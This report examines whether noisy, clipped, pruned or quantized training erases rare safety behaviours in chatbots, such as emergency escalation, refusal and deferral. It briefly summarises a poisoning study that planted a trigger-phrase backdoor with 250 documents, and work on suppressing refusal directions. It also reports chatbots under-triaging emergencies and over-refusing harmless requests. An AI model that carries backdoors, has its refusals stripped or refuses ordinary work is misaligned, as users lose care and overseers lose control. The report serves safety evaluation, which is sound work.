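# Whether noisy or constrained training erases rare safety-critical behaviours

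## The question and the constraints it concerns

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn first from enormous amounts of text and then from smaller sets of examples that teach them how to treat users. Developers often restrict their models on purpose. They may cap the influence of any single example, add random noise to protect the people whose data they use, or shrink the finished model so that it runs on a cheaper chip. In this report, a "constraint" is any limit or disturbance that a developer imposes on the training or on the finished model.

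Researchers have suspected since at least 2019 that constraints on a model harm its performance in some cases more than others. *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019) showed that compressed image classifiers kept nearly all of their average accuracy but got worse on the long tail, the many kinds of case that are each rare. *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (2019) described a similar pattern for training with added noise. For chatbots the concern is safety, because some of the most important behaviours are needed in very few conversations.

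Take a chatbot that should escalate when a user describes a heart attack, which means handing the case to emergency services or a human instead of answering as usual. The heart attack is the trigger, and suppose it comes up in 1 of every 10,000 conversations. The original model escalates correctly 95% of the time. Its constrained counterpart manages 50%, and is otherwise just as good. The share of all conversations that the model handles correctly then falls by

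$$0.0001 \times (95 - 50) = 0.0045 \text{ percentage points.}$$

A model that scored 90% now scores 89.9955%. Even if an evaluator graded about 44 million randomly drawn conversations, the typical sampling error in the overall score would be as large as this drop.

The trigger rate in this example is realistic. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the company estimated that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.05% contain signs of suicidal thinking. Users were sending about 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, according to UNU's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, a summary from the United Nations University. At that volume 0.01% is 250,000 messages a day, and a fall from 95% to 50% would add 112,500 badly handled ones. (This is rough: OpenAI calls its estimates provisional, and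 not every such message needs escalation.)

Ordinary test sets are far too small to catch this by luck. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) puts their usual size at hundreds to thousands of queries, compared with billions a day in deployment. A random sample of 1,000 conversations has about a 90% chance of including none about a heart attack. OpenAI therefore tests its models on sets of more than 1,000 deliberately difficult conversations as well as on live traffic.

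An average can also stay the same because changes in opposite directions cancel out. *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026) cites a finding by Dutta and colleagues that compression changed between 5% and 13.6% of answers from right to wrong or from wrong to right, while overall accuracy fell by less than 2%.

### Weights, gradients and the four constraints

A model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine how it turns an input into an output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by over 100 experts, describes them as the strengths of the connections between a network's processing nodes. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps. At each step, the software takes a batch of examples and computes the loss, a number that grows as the model's output departs from what the examples show. It then calculates which direction to move each weight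 to reduce the loss, and moves each one slightly in that direction. Google's *Linear regression*, a lesson for beginners, describes the same process for a model with a single weight and a constant.

The gradient is what supplies the direction. It is a list with one entry per weight, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. Training goes the opposite way:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \eta \cdot \frac{1}{|B|} \sum_{x \in B} g(x)$$

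Here θ stands for the weights, B for the batch, g(x) for the gradient of one example and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. If the gradient entry for some weight averages 2 over the batch and the learning rate is 0.01, that weight goes down by 0.02.

If an example's gradient is longer than a threshold C during training, per-example clipping scales it down to length C without changing its direction. With C = 1, a gradient of length 5 shrinks to length 1, and one of length 0.8 stays the same. Clipping is also common in non-private training, but there it usually happens after the gradients are averaged, so it limits the batch's gradient and not each example's.

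Gradient noise also acts during training, when the software adds a random number to each entry of the gradient at every step. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) combined this noise with per-example clipping in a method called DP-SGD. DP-SGD provides a mathematical guarantee that limits how much one example can change the trained model. The privacy budget ε sets this limit, and a smaller ε is stricter. *VaultGemma* (2025) presents an openly released language model with 1 billion weights, trained from start to finish under such a guarantee.

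Pruning sets some of a finished model's weights to zero, or removes whole neurons or layers. *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* (Wu, Semenova and colleagues, 2026) tested several versions, including a common pattern that keeps two of every four consecutive weights.

Quantization stores the weights at lower precision. At 4 bits, each stored weight can take only one of sixteen values, so the software rounds the original number to one of them. Developers usually do this after training too. *Saying, Not Knowing* (Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak, 2026) reports that freely downloadable models commonly reach home computers in quantized form, and counts over 200,000 builds in one popular format on Hugging Face, a site where people share models.

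### Three meanings of "rare"

A behaviour can be rare in that few training examples teach it (a low training count), few real conversations call for it (a low trigger rate), or the model seldom produces it even when given a prompt that might bring it out (a low output probability). These kinds of rarity are easy to confuse, and evidence about one is only weak evidence about the others.

Mental-health emergencies have a low trigger rate, but their training count can't be inferred from it. A developer can write ten thousand training examples for a situation that arises once in ten thousand conversations. More than 170 clinicians supported OpenAI's work on mental-health emergencies, some by writing ideal responses to such prompts.

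A model can be very likely to output words that are rare in ordinary text, and so presumably rare in its training data. Singh and colleagues gave small models 429 rare English words and asked for sentences that used them. The prompt supplied the word, so writing it took little knowledge. One model with about a billion weights, compressed to roughly 2.6 bits per weight, still used "dirge" in every test sentence. When the researchers asked it for a definition, it generated a reply that "dirge" was not recognised as an official English word.

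Jones and colleagues studied the reverse combination, a frequent prompt with an improbable output. They defined the elicitation probability of a query as the chance that a sampled response shows a given behaviour, and found many queries for which it was below 1% but above zero. A model may receive a request for a dangerous recipe every hour and refuse nearly every time, but with enough attempts someone still gets the recipe.

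Another useful measure is an output's probability across all traffic, which is how *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) frames the problem. This probability is the trigger rate multiplied by the chance of the output when the trigger is present. In the heart-attack case, missed escalations rise from 5 per million conversations to 50 per million. Random sampling is of little use for probabilities this small, because a sample of n conversations will almost always contain no cases of anything much rarer than 1 in n. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) treats probabilities from 1 in 100,000 down to 1 in a billion as too small for simple sampling to measure, and this range includes the original model's 5 per million.

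Rare cases are often difficult, but rarity and difficulty are different properties. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, the images most affected by pruning were also harder for people to classify. An apparent loss on rare cases may therefore be due to their difficulty rather than their rarity.

### Failing to learn and losing what was learned

The question of whether constraints "erase" rare behaviours conflates two cases. A constraint may prevent the model from ever learning a behaviour, or it may remove one the model has already learned. Only the second case is erasure in the strict sense.

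The digit experiments in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* test whether a model can learn a rare class, not whether it forgets one it has already learned. The researchers trained a classifier on handwritten digits, with 500 images of the 8 and 6,000 of each other digit. When they cut the 8s to 50 images, clipping and noise kept the model from learning the digit at any privacy budget below 10.

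Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, tested both whether noisy training stops a model from learning new facts and whether it erases what the model already knows. They first trained GPT-2, a small, older language model, on invented facts such as the capitals of fictional countries. Without noise, the model recalled facts that appeared once in each pass through the data. At privacy budgets of 13 and below, it learned none of them, not even those that appeared 60 times in each of 15 passes. In another experiment, they took GPT-J, a larger model that had already been trained without noise, and trained it further on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles with DP-SGD. They found no significant difference between what it still knew about articles from its original training data and what a model given the same further training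 without noise knew.

So noise can be strong enough to block new facts without disturbing old ones. This evidence is only suggestive, because the two experiments used different models and budgets, and recalling a country's capital is different from having a habit of escalating. Still, a developer who adds noise late in training should worry about different behaviours from one who adds it at the start.

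Erasure is easiest to see with quantization. *QUAIL* (2026) explains why rounding can undo a late change to a model. Suppose the weights run from −0.8 to 0.8. Four bits divide that range into sixteen buckets, each 0.1 wide. If the last stage of training moved a weight from 0.32 to 0.34, both values fall in the bucket from 0.3 to 0.4 and round to the same number, so rounding erases the update. For a weight that starts at a random place in its bucket, a change of 0.02 has an 80% chance of being erased this way. The paper studies unlearning, the deliberate removal of knowledge from a model, where rounding brings the unwanted knowledge back. Safety training also tends to come late, but whether its updates are small enough to be erased has to be measured, especially since the effect of 4-bit rounding differs between models. In the tests of *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's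 Safety Behaviour?* (2026), rounding made one chat model more likely to continue a compliant reply that the testers had started for it, made another less compliant with prompts designed to get round its safeguards, and caused no significant shift in a third.

To show erasure, an evaluator needs the same model before and after the constraint, whereas showing failure to acquire takes two training runs from the same starting point, one of them without the constraint. A model may also learn a behaviour and lose it within a single run. *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning* (Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues, 2018) defines a "forgetting event" as a training example going from correct to incorrect during training, and reports that this happens often to some examples even in ordinary training. A model that comes out of noisy training unable to escalate may therefore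 have learned to do it and then lost it, which an evaluator can determine only by testing copies saved during the run.

### Measuring a disproportionate loss

Saying that rare behaviours suffer "more" requires a measure, and three are in common use. The absolute drop is the original model's success rate minus the constrained model's, in percentage points. Retention is the constrained model's success rate divided by the original's. Growth in errors is the constrained model's failure rate divided by the original's. Suppose a common behaviour falls from 90% to 80% and a rare one from 50% to 42%:

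| | Common behaviour | Rare behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 90% → 80% | 50% → 42% |
| Absolute drop | 10 points | 8 points |
| Retention | 88.9% | 84% |
| Growth in errors | 2.0 times (10% → 20%) | 1.16 times (50% → 58%) |

The common behaviour loses more points, and its errors double while those of the rare behaviour grow by about a sixth. However, the rare behaviour retains a smaller share of its original performance. All of these figures are correct, and they can support either conclusion depending on which measure is used. A claim that a constraint harms rare behaviours more is therefore close to meaningless unless it names its measure.

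The same disagreement arises in other data. *Race and Mortality Revisited* (Scanlan, 2014), a critique of how researchers measure gaps between social groups, shows that relative differences in success and in failure tend to move in opposite directions as an outcome becomes more or less common. In one example, 95% of a stronger group and 87% of a weaker group pass a test. Raising the pass mark lowers the rates to 80% and 63%. Although both groups faced the same change, the pass rate fell 15 points in the stronger group and 24 in the weaker. The stronger group retained 84% of its passes and the weaker group 72%, but failures grew fourfold in the stronger group and less than threefold in the weaker. A constraint that damaged every behaviour equally could produce the same pattern because the rare behaviours were less reliable to begin with, so low retention on rare behaviours is weak evidence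 that rarity caused the loss.

Absolute and relative gaps move in the same direction less often when the starting rates are further apart. *Measuring health disparities* ran simulations that raised disease rates at random in two groups. The two gaps moved in the same direction 97% of the time when the groups started at 20% and 19%, but only half the time when they started at 20% and 0.1%.

The absolute drop is usually the place to start for a safety decision, because multiplying it by the number of triggers gives how many more people the model fails. It can understate the damage to a behaviour that was almost perfect. A fall from 99.9% to 99.7% is only 0.2 percentage points, with retention of 99.8%, but it triples the failures. Retention is a better measure of how much of an ability survived. Wu and colleagues tested models on facts about well-known and obscure subjects, and found that facts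 about the well-known subjects usually stayed the most accurate after pruning or quantization, yet had the lowest retention.

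## Listing the behaviours at risk and how often each is needed

Before measuring what a constraint removed, an evaluator needs to list the behaviours the model might lose. Most lists should include escalating medical and suicidal emergencies, refusing hazardous requests in unusual domains, deferring to a human when unsure, and stopping before an irreversible action. Each entry should state how often the behaviour is needed, how many training examples show it, and an estimate of the harm a miss would cause.

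Developers seldom publish training counts, so outsiders generally have to treat them as unknown. To find the count for a behaviour, the developer searches the safety-training data for the trigger and keeps the examples whose response shows the right behaviour. If 2,000 examples mention chest pain but 1,900 of them are textbook questions, the training count for escalating chest pain is closer to 100. It also helps to note how many different situations those 100 examples cover, since they may all be rewordings of one conversation. When safety training works by scoring the model's own replies, the developer instead counts the scored conversations that contain the trigger.

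### Emergencies: how often they come up

The trigger rate depends on whether it is measured per user or per message. In October 2025, OpenAI also estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users (1,500 per million) have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. For possible psychosis or mania, it estimated 0.07% of weekly users, seven times the share of messages. The share of users is more useful for estimating how many people a failure could reach, and the share of messages for estimating how many replies could go wrong.

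OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes cases in which the danger becomes clear only over a long conversation or across several separate ones, so a count of single messages misses them. The update gives no new rates.

Counting rare events with an automatic classifier is also error-prone. OpenAI compares it to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose a million conversations include 100 emergencies, and a classifier catches 90% of them but also flags 0.1% of everything else. It flags about 1,090 conversations, of which only 90 are emergencies, so the raw count is roughly eleven times the true number. To correct the count, reviewers read a sample of the flagged conversations and find that about 8% are real emergencies. Multiplying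 the 1,090 flags by 8%, then dividing by the 90% catch rate, gives an estimate of about 100.

For medical emergencies the developer may have to build the rate from parts. Hua, Na and Ayubcha (2026), in *CARE-Bench*, cite a study of more than 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's Copilot, nearly one in five of which concerned the user's own symptoms or a condition. If 5% of a service's conversations are about health, a fifth of those are about personal symptoms, and 1% of those describe an emergency, the trigger rate is

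$$0.05 \times 0.2 \times 0.01 = 0.0001,$$

or 1 in 10,000. The first and last factors here are guesses, which a developer can replace by labelling a sample of its own traffic.

### Emergencies: how well models escalate

The usual measure of failure is under-triage, which means recommending less urgent care than the case needs. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots on 112 written psychiatric cases at four levels of urgency. The chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 emergency trials (5.5%). In all 23, they recommended an assessment within 24 to 48 hours instead of immediately and reported high confidence. Their explanations often described a severe deterioration, then justified the delay by the absence of suicidal intent, violence or some other classic sign of an emergency.

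Ramaswamy and colleagues found a far higher rate in ChatGPT Health, a consumer product that OpenAI launched in January 2026. It under-triaged 52% of emergencies, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. Epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026) reports that the product caught strokes and severe allergic reactions but missed early respiratory failure and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. In one case that DHInsights describes, it explained the danger but still advised waiting. An evaluator should therefore score the action a model recommends, since a good explanation doesn't guarantee a good recommendation.

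The 52% is uncertain, though. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, point out that it rests on four cases in 16 variants each, with 33 failures in 64 responses. When they tested six other models on the same four cases, under-triage was 17% with the original exam-style prompt, 50% when the models answered a patient-style message in free text, and 21% when they answered that same message with a single letter. Every failure in free text was advice to get care the same day, which the graders had to place in the "24–48 hours" category. Changing the format changed the result by more than many constraints would, so the original and the constrained model must be given exactly the same test.

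Judging by other models, ChatGPT Health seems more likely to have missed the diabetic emergency because the case was difficult than because such cases are rare in training. One reviewer of the study thought the missed emergencies likely reflected the distribution of the training data (*Peer Review File*). But when Fraile Navarro and colleagues wrote a more obvious version of the diabetic case, five models sent the patient to emergency care in all 125 trials. One of the five, Claude Opus, did so in only 9 of 16 variants of the original, subtler case. Both versions had the same diagnosis, so its frequency in the training data presumably doesn't explain the difference.

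Hidden emergencies are harder still. In *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake*, Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues (2026) created 256 simulated patients designed to provoke unsafe behaviour. They counted how often a model missed red flags, meaning it failed to notice or ask about warning signs of acute harm. They also counted under-triage, which they define as failing to direct someone in a life-threatening crisis to urgent or emergency care. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite missed red flags in 10.9% of cases and under-triaged 30.5%. Further training on simulated interviews cut these rates to 6.2% and 12.9%. In many of the remaining failures, the patient concealed a crisis behind ordinary physical complaints. A filter on the model's output can block a dangerous prescription, but it can't correct the model's failure to ask a question.

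Some escalation depends on parts of the product outside the model. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, from the non-profit Common Sense Media, reports that testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new parent-linked accounts and no alert arrived. OpenAI replied that most of the tests may have ended before the alerts became active, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese news report relaying Reuters. Common Sense Media answered that some accounts had been linked for long enough. The failure may have nothing to do with the model's weights, so an evaluator measuring the effect of a constraint should test the model on its own as well as inside the product.

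False alarms matter as well as misses, because a model that sent everyone to hospital would miss no emergencies. Of the 786 errors that Weilnhammer and colleagues counted, 97% overstated the urgency, and the chatbots that missed fewer emergencies tended to overstate the urgency of other cases more. Excess caution can also do harm. In *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful*, Suhas, Sherrill and colleagues (2026) found that models inserted crisis resources and false reassurance into therapy exercises that work by having the patient face a distressing memory. If a constrained model misses fewer emergencies than the original model, the evaluator should check whether it has just become more alarmist.

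### Refusal is several behaviours

The inventory should list refusal by category rather than on a single line, and OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* shows why. It compares the August and October versions of GPT-5 on difficult prompts by category, with 1 as a perfect score. Threatening harassment rose from 0.653 to 0.706 and advice on violent crime from 0.782 to 0.834, while extremism fell from 0.933 to 0.925. Mental health rose from 0.273 to 0.926. The average over twelve of the categories rose from 0.74 to 0.88, but about two-thirds of that rise came from mental health and emotional reliance, which often test how the model replies rather than whether it refuses. Anyone who saw only the average would think refusals had improved much more than they did, and wouldn't know that the extremism score had fallen.

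ChatGPT's teen mode was also uneven in the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests, where it kept refusing explicit sexual roleplay while other protections failed. Models' refusals in different domains also seem to be partly separate, since researchers can edit a very large model's weights to weaken its refusals of cybersecurity requests in particular.

A test built from common harmful requests can therefore miss damage to how a model handles rare ones. Suppose 1 in 1,000 harmful requests concerns something unusual, such as tampering with railway signals. A random test of 500 harmful requests will probably include none of these, and a single reply would be very little evidence of how often the model refuses them. Each unusual domain needs its own set of purpose-written prompts.

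The trigger rate for such a domain may be too low to observe, but an evaluator can still estimate an upper limit. If reviewers read n randomly chosen conversations and find no such request, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/n. For example, finding none in 30,000 conversations suggests a rate below 1 in 10,000. Training examples also have to be counted separately for each domain, because a thousand examples of refusing to write threats may do little to teach a model to refuse requests about railway signals.

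### Deferring when unsure and stopping before irreversible actions

When should a model hand a decision to a human? DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, answer with a simple cost comparison. Let p be the probability that the model's decision is right, $c_w$ the cost of acting on a wrong decision and $c_\ell$ the cost of the human's time. Acting has an expected cost of $(1-p)c_w$, and escalating always costs $c_\ell$. Escalating is cheaper when

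$$p < 1 - \frac{c_\ell}{c_w}.$$

If an error is four times as bad as asking, the model should ask whenever it is less than 75% likely to be right. If the action is irreversible and an error is 2,000 times as bad as asking, the threshold is 99.95%.

The researchers tested eight models on recorded human decisions, such as whether a lender approved a loan or whether a guest cancelled a hotel booking. Each model made a prediction, with a hint about how accurate such predictions tend to be, and then either acted on the prediction or escalated. A model's implicit threshold was the accuracy at which it escalated half the time. These thresholds ranged from 53% to over 100%. A threshold over 100% means that the model would escalate more often than not even if it were certain to be right. Two closely related models, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano, had thresholds of 53% and 91%. Models also overestimated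 their own accuracy in 66% of the combinations of model and condition. Newer models may do better, but because thresholds can vary this much between closely related models, an evaluator has to measure the threshold in both the original and the constrained model.

Asking a question is a milder way to defer, and models are poor at it too. Hua and colleagues gave 11 models medical conversations and a short instruction to be brief, safe and focused on what to do. When the right next step was to ask for more information, only 33.5% of replies did.

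The model's own uncertainty triggers deferral, so a constraint that makes the model less accurate creates more cases in which it should defer, even if users ask the same questions. The evaluator should therefore estimate the trigger rate separately for each model, by checking how often its answers on a labelled sample of traffic fall below the threshold. The training count is the number of examples in which the correct response was to ask or hand over.

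Irreversible actions are easier to count. A model that acts through software leaves a log, so the developer can search it for commands that delete files, send messages or make payments, and have reviewers judge which needed a human's approval. For the training count, the developer looks for examples in which the model stopped before a command that needed approval. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju treat every irreversible command as a decision not to escalate, so their rule applies here too. But their experiments involved only predictions, so they are weak evidence about whether a model would stop before deleting a database.

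### How large a loss is acceptable

The expected number of misses per week is the number of weekly conversations N, times the trigger rate t, times the miss rate. To compare behaviours, the developer also needs to measure the harm of a miss in a common unit, and the harm of one unnecessary escalation is a convenient choice. A developer could ask emergency doctors how many needless referrals they would accept to prevent one missed heart attack. If they say 100, a missed heart attack counts as 100 units.

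Suppose the developer decides that a constraint may add at most H units of harm per week for each behaviour. The largest acceptable drop in the success rate is then

$$d_{\max} = \frac{H}{N \times t \times c},$$

where c is the cost of a miss. The table uses invented numbers for a service with 10 million conversations a week and a limit of H = 1,000 units.

| Behaviour | Trigger rate | Triggers a week | Original's misses a week | Cost of a miss | Largest acceptable drop |
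|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escalating a medical emergency | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 50 (5%) | 100 | 1 point |
| Escalating a suicidal crisis | 1 in 2,000 | 5,000 | 250 (5%) | 100 | 0.2 points |
| Refusing an unusual hazardous request | 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 | 1 (10%) | 10,000 | 1 point |
| Deferring when unsure | 1 in 100 | 100,000 | 30,000 (30%) | 4 | 0.25 points |
| Stopping before an irreversible action | 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 5 (5%) | 2,000 | 0.5 points |

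For medical emergencies, 1,000 units allow ten extra misses a week. With 1,000 triggers a week, the success rate can fall from 95% to 94% within this limit. The constrained model in the heart-attack example, whose success rate fell to 50%, would add 450 misses a week, 45 times the limit. Deferral gets one of the strictest limits, even though each miss does little harm, because its trigger is so common.

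The developer should set these limits before testing the constrained model, so that the results can't influence them. If the trigger rate is uncertain, it is safer to use the high end of the range, because tripling the rate cuts the acceptable drop to a third. Limits this tight are hard to check. Detecting a one-point drop can take thousands of test cases, and the clinicians who graded ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

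The limit for hazardous requests is probably too lenient, because these requests become more frequent once the model stops refusing them. Someone who notices the change can repeat the request and tell others, whereas the rate of heart attacks doesn't depend on how well the chatbot is working. A limit based on last month's traffic will therefore understate the harm.

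## How a model learns a behaviour it rarely sees

Two models can train on the same number of examples of a behaviour and still differ in how easily a constraint would damage it. Suppose each trained on 100 examples of sending someone with a heart attack to emergency help. One model memorised the behaviour from those 100 examples alone. The other also trained on thousands of examples about strokes, overdoses and house fires, and learned to send people in danger to emergency help generally, which covers heart attacks too.

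A constraint could erase a memorised behaviour while leaving every common behaviour intact, because the memorised behaviour depends on a small change that a few examples made to the weights. A borrowed behaviour should survive about as well as the common behaviours that use the same mechanism. If the mechanism breaks, those common behaviours break too, and an ordinary test will probably detect the failure.

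### Why accuracy on rare cases can require memorising

Image classifiers usually fit almost all of their training labels, including the wrong ones. According to the standard theory, this should make them worse on new images. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argued that when data are long-tailed, a model has to fit its training labels this closely to get near the best possible accuracy.

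In Feldman's setting, each category is a mixture of subpopulations. Photographs of birds, for example, divide by species, angle and background. A few subpopulations are common and very many are rare, but the model isn't given this information in advance. It can't predict well on a subpopulation until it has been trained on at least one example from it.

In a training set of n examples, some subpopulations will appear exactly once. Such a singleton may come from a subpopulation with a frequency of about 1/n, which makes up a small but real part of future data. Learning its label then improves accuracy on all the similar cases to come. Or it may be an outlier, so rare that nothing like it will ever turn up again, and learning its label gains almost nothing. A single example can't reveal which of these it is. A model that ignores singletons to avoid the outliers therefore also loses the useful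 ones, and in a long-tailed distribution the useful ones add up to a lot. Feldman proved that

$$\text{error} \;\ge\; \text{best possible error} + \tau \times (\text{expected number of singletons the model gets wrong}),$$

where τ is the average frequency of a subpopulation that has turned up exactly once.

Feldman works through a case with 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 examples, where the second most common subpopulation is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. About 17% of the examples are singletons, and τ is about 0.47/n. With ten equally common labels, a model that guesses on singletons gets 90% of them wrong. This puts its error about 7 percentage points (0.17 × 0.9 × 0.47) above the best possible error, which is only about 15%.

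Memorisation here means the probability that a model gets an example right when the example is in its training data, minus the probability that it does so when only that example is left out. If those probabilities are 90% and 20%, the score is 0.7. A score near zero means that the model could already learn the answer from the rest of the data.

Anything that limits memorisation therefore reduces accuracy, and the reduction can be larger for rarer groups. Feldman applies this to model compression and to private training, whose guarantee rules out memorising single labels when the privacy budget is small.

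The argument that models must memorise rare examples is weakest, at least for chatbots, where it assumes that the rest of the data can't predict a rare subpopulation's label. When it can, the model doesn't need to memorise those examples. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, describes a later proof that singletons need memorising, but according to the survey it is unclear how far such results extend to more typical datasets.

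### Testing the theory one example at a time

Measuring memorisation directly would mean retraining the model without each example in turn, which takes millions of training runs. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) instead trained thousands of image classifiers, each on a random 70% of the data. For any training image, some classifiers had seen it and some hadn't, so they could compare the two groups' accuracy on that image and on every test image.

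They then looked for test images that models classified more accurately, by at least 15 percentage points, when the training data included a particular memorised image of the same class. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, had 1,462 such test images, or 2.9% of its test set. For 1,298 of them, only one training image had an effect that large. CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 classes, had 888, or 8.9%.

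Next they removed all of these influential training images from CIFAR-100 and trained again. Overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 73.5%, but accuracy on the affected test images fell from 72.1% to 45.4%, which accounts for nearly all of the overall drop.

Some of the effect comes from how people assembled the datasets. The pairs with the strongest influence were nearly always near-duplicates or photographs from one session. But over 80% of the pairs had a weaker influence, and most of these were images that looked alike but didn't come from the same set. The theory also seems to apply to language, since *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) tested it on text tasks and found that the most memorised examples tended to be atypical.

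A behaviour with 100 training examples may still include singletons, cases that appear only once. Among 100 conversations about heart attacks, there may be just one in which the user feels only jaw pain and nausea. On Feldman's account, the model has to learn how to respond to all such cases from that one conversation, unless it can work out the right response from something else it has learned.

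### Borrowing from common cases

A model can often learn a behaviour it rarely sees if it also trains on similar examples. In experiments with invented biographies, *Physics of Language Models* (2023) tested a model on questions about a "minority" group of people, for whom it had limited training text. The model answered 4.4% correctly. The researchers then added biographies of a separate "celebrity" group, each written in several different ways. Accuracy on the minority group rose to 86.8%, although the training text about that group hadn't changed. Celebrity biographies in a different form helped much less.

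For safety behaviours, the best evidence of borrowing concerns refusal and comes from studying a model's activations. These are the numbers the model computes while it processes a prompt, unlike its weights, which stay fixed after training. At each step the activations form a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, and a "direction" is a particular pattern of change across that list.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, compared the average activations for harmful and harmless requests in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights. In each model, a single direction in the activations largely controlled refusal. Suppressing it mostly stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones as well. One model, for example, declined to list the benefits of yoga, saying that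 yoga could be dangerous.

If refusals depend on a single direction in the model's activations, the model may learn to refuse to help someone tamper with railway signals even if it sees very few examples of that request, because thousands of examples about bombs, fraud and harassment strengthen the same mechanism. The model would only have to recognise that the railway request is harmful.

Later work found that more than one direction controls refusal. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found several directions that control it independently of one another, and cone-shaped regions in which every direction controls it. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked at refusals of eleven kinds of request, from hate speech to questions with too little information to answer, and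 found a different direction for each. The similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. When the direction for harmful content was suppressed, the models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of requests that were unclear, incomplete or beyond their abilities.

Even so, the eleven kinds of refusal had a lot in common. Joad and colleagues broke the activations down into simpler features and found a small core that all kinds of refusal used, plus a larger set of features that appeared in only one or a few kinds, such as those for legal disclaimers. Strengthening any of the eleven directions made the models refuse more of everything. This suggests that a rare kind of refusal uses the shared core but has to learn its more specific features. The experiments used three models of about 7 to 9 billion weights, and larger models may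 be organised differently.

### Do shared mechanisms survive better?

*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) offers fairly direct evidence that they do. The researchers split part of a 7-billion-weight language model into components and ranked these by how sharply disturbing each one would change the loss averaged over many inputs. Components that many inputs use rank high because their effects add up, while components that each matter only to their own particular examples rank low because their effects mostly average out. The researchers then removed the low-ranked components from three layers and compared the edited model's scores with the original's.

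| Task | Retention |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic-heavy mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

Among kinds of fact, the most frequent, such as a country's largest city, barely changed. One of the least frequent, the name of a company's chief executive, lost 78% of its original accuracy. (The ordering by frequency is only approximate.)

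Frequency alone doesn't easily explain why arithmetic declined more than factual recall, since sums are hardly rare in training text. An ability seems to survive better when many different tasks use its mechanisms, and appearing often in training doesn't guarantee that.

The edit was also designed to remove components that few inputs use. Rounding changes every weight slightly, and pruning methods use various criteria to select what to remove. The experiment therefore shows which abilities depend on such rarely used components, but it doesn't show that any given constraint will damage those components most.

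### Count or share?

If a developer doubles the ordinary training data but keeps the same number of examples of a rare behaviour, the share of the data that teaches the behaviour falls by about half. Does the model then learn it less well?

A model can apparently learn one narrow kind of behaviour, producing gibberish whenever a certain phrase appears, even when very little of its training text demonstrates it. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute report that 250 documents were enough to plant this behaviour in models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion weights, while 100 were too few. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest's, and they worked about equally well in both. In later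 fine-tuning, the number of poisoned examples also mattered much more than their share, even when the researchers increased the ordinary examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

This is mildly reassuring, since it suggests that a large number of ordinary conversations needn't stop a model from learning from a few hundred good examples. But a fixed phrase is much easier to recognise than a heart attack, which users describe in many different ways, so escalation may need many more than 250 examples. The order of training also matters, as a planted behaviour slowly weakened when Souly and colleagues continued training on ordinary text alone.

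In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text and found that how much a model learns from the biographies can depend heavily on their share of the mixture. When biographies made up 20% of the mixture, a model with 70 million weights recalled almost nothing from them, even after training on each one about 3,000 times. Accuracy began to climb steadily only once the share passed about 30%. They attribute this to the model's limited capacity, which training uses wherever it reduces the loss most. Below the threshold, that means learning ordinary text rather than the biographies.

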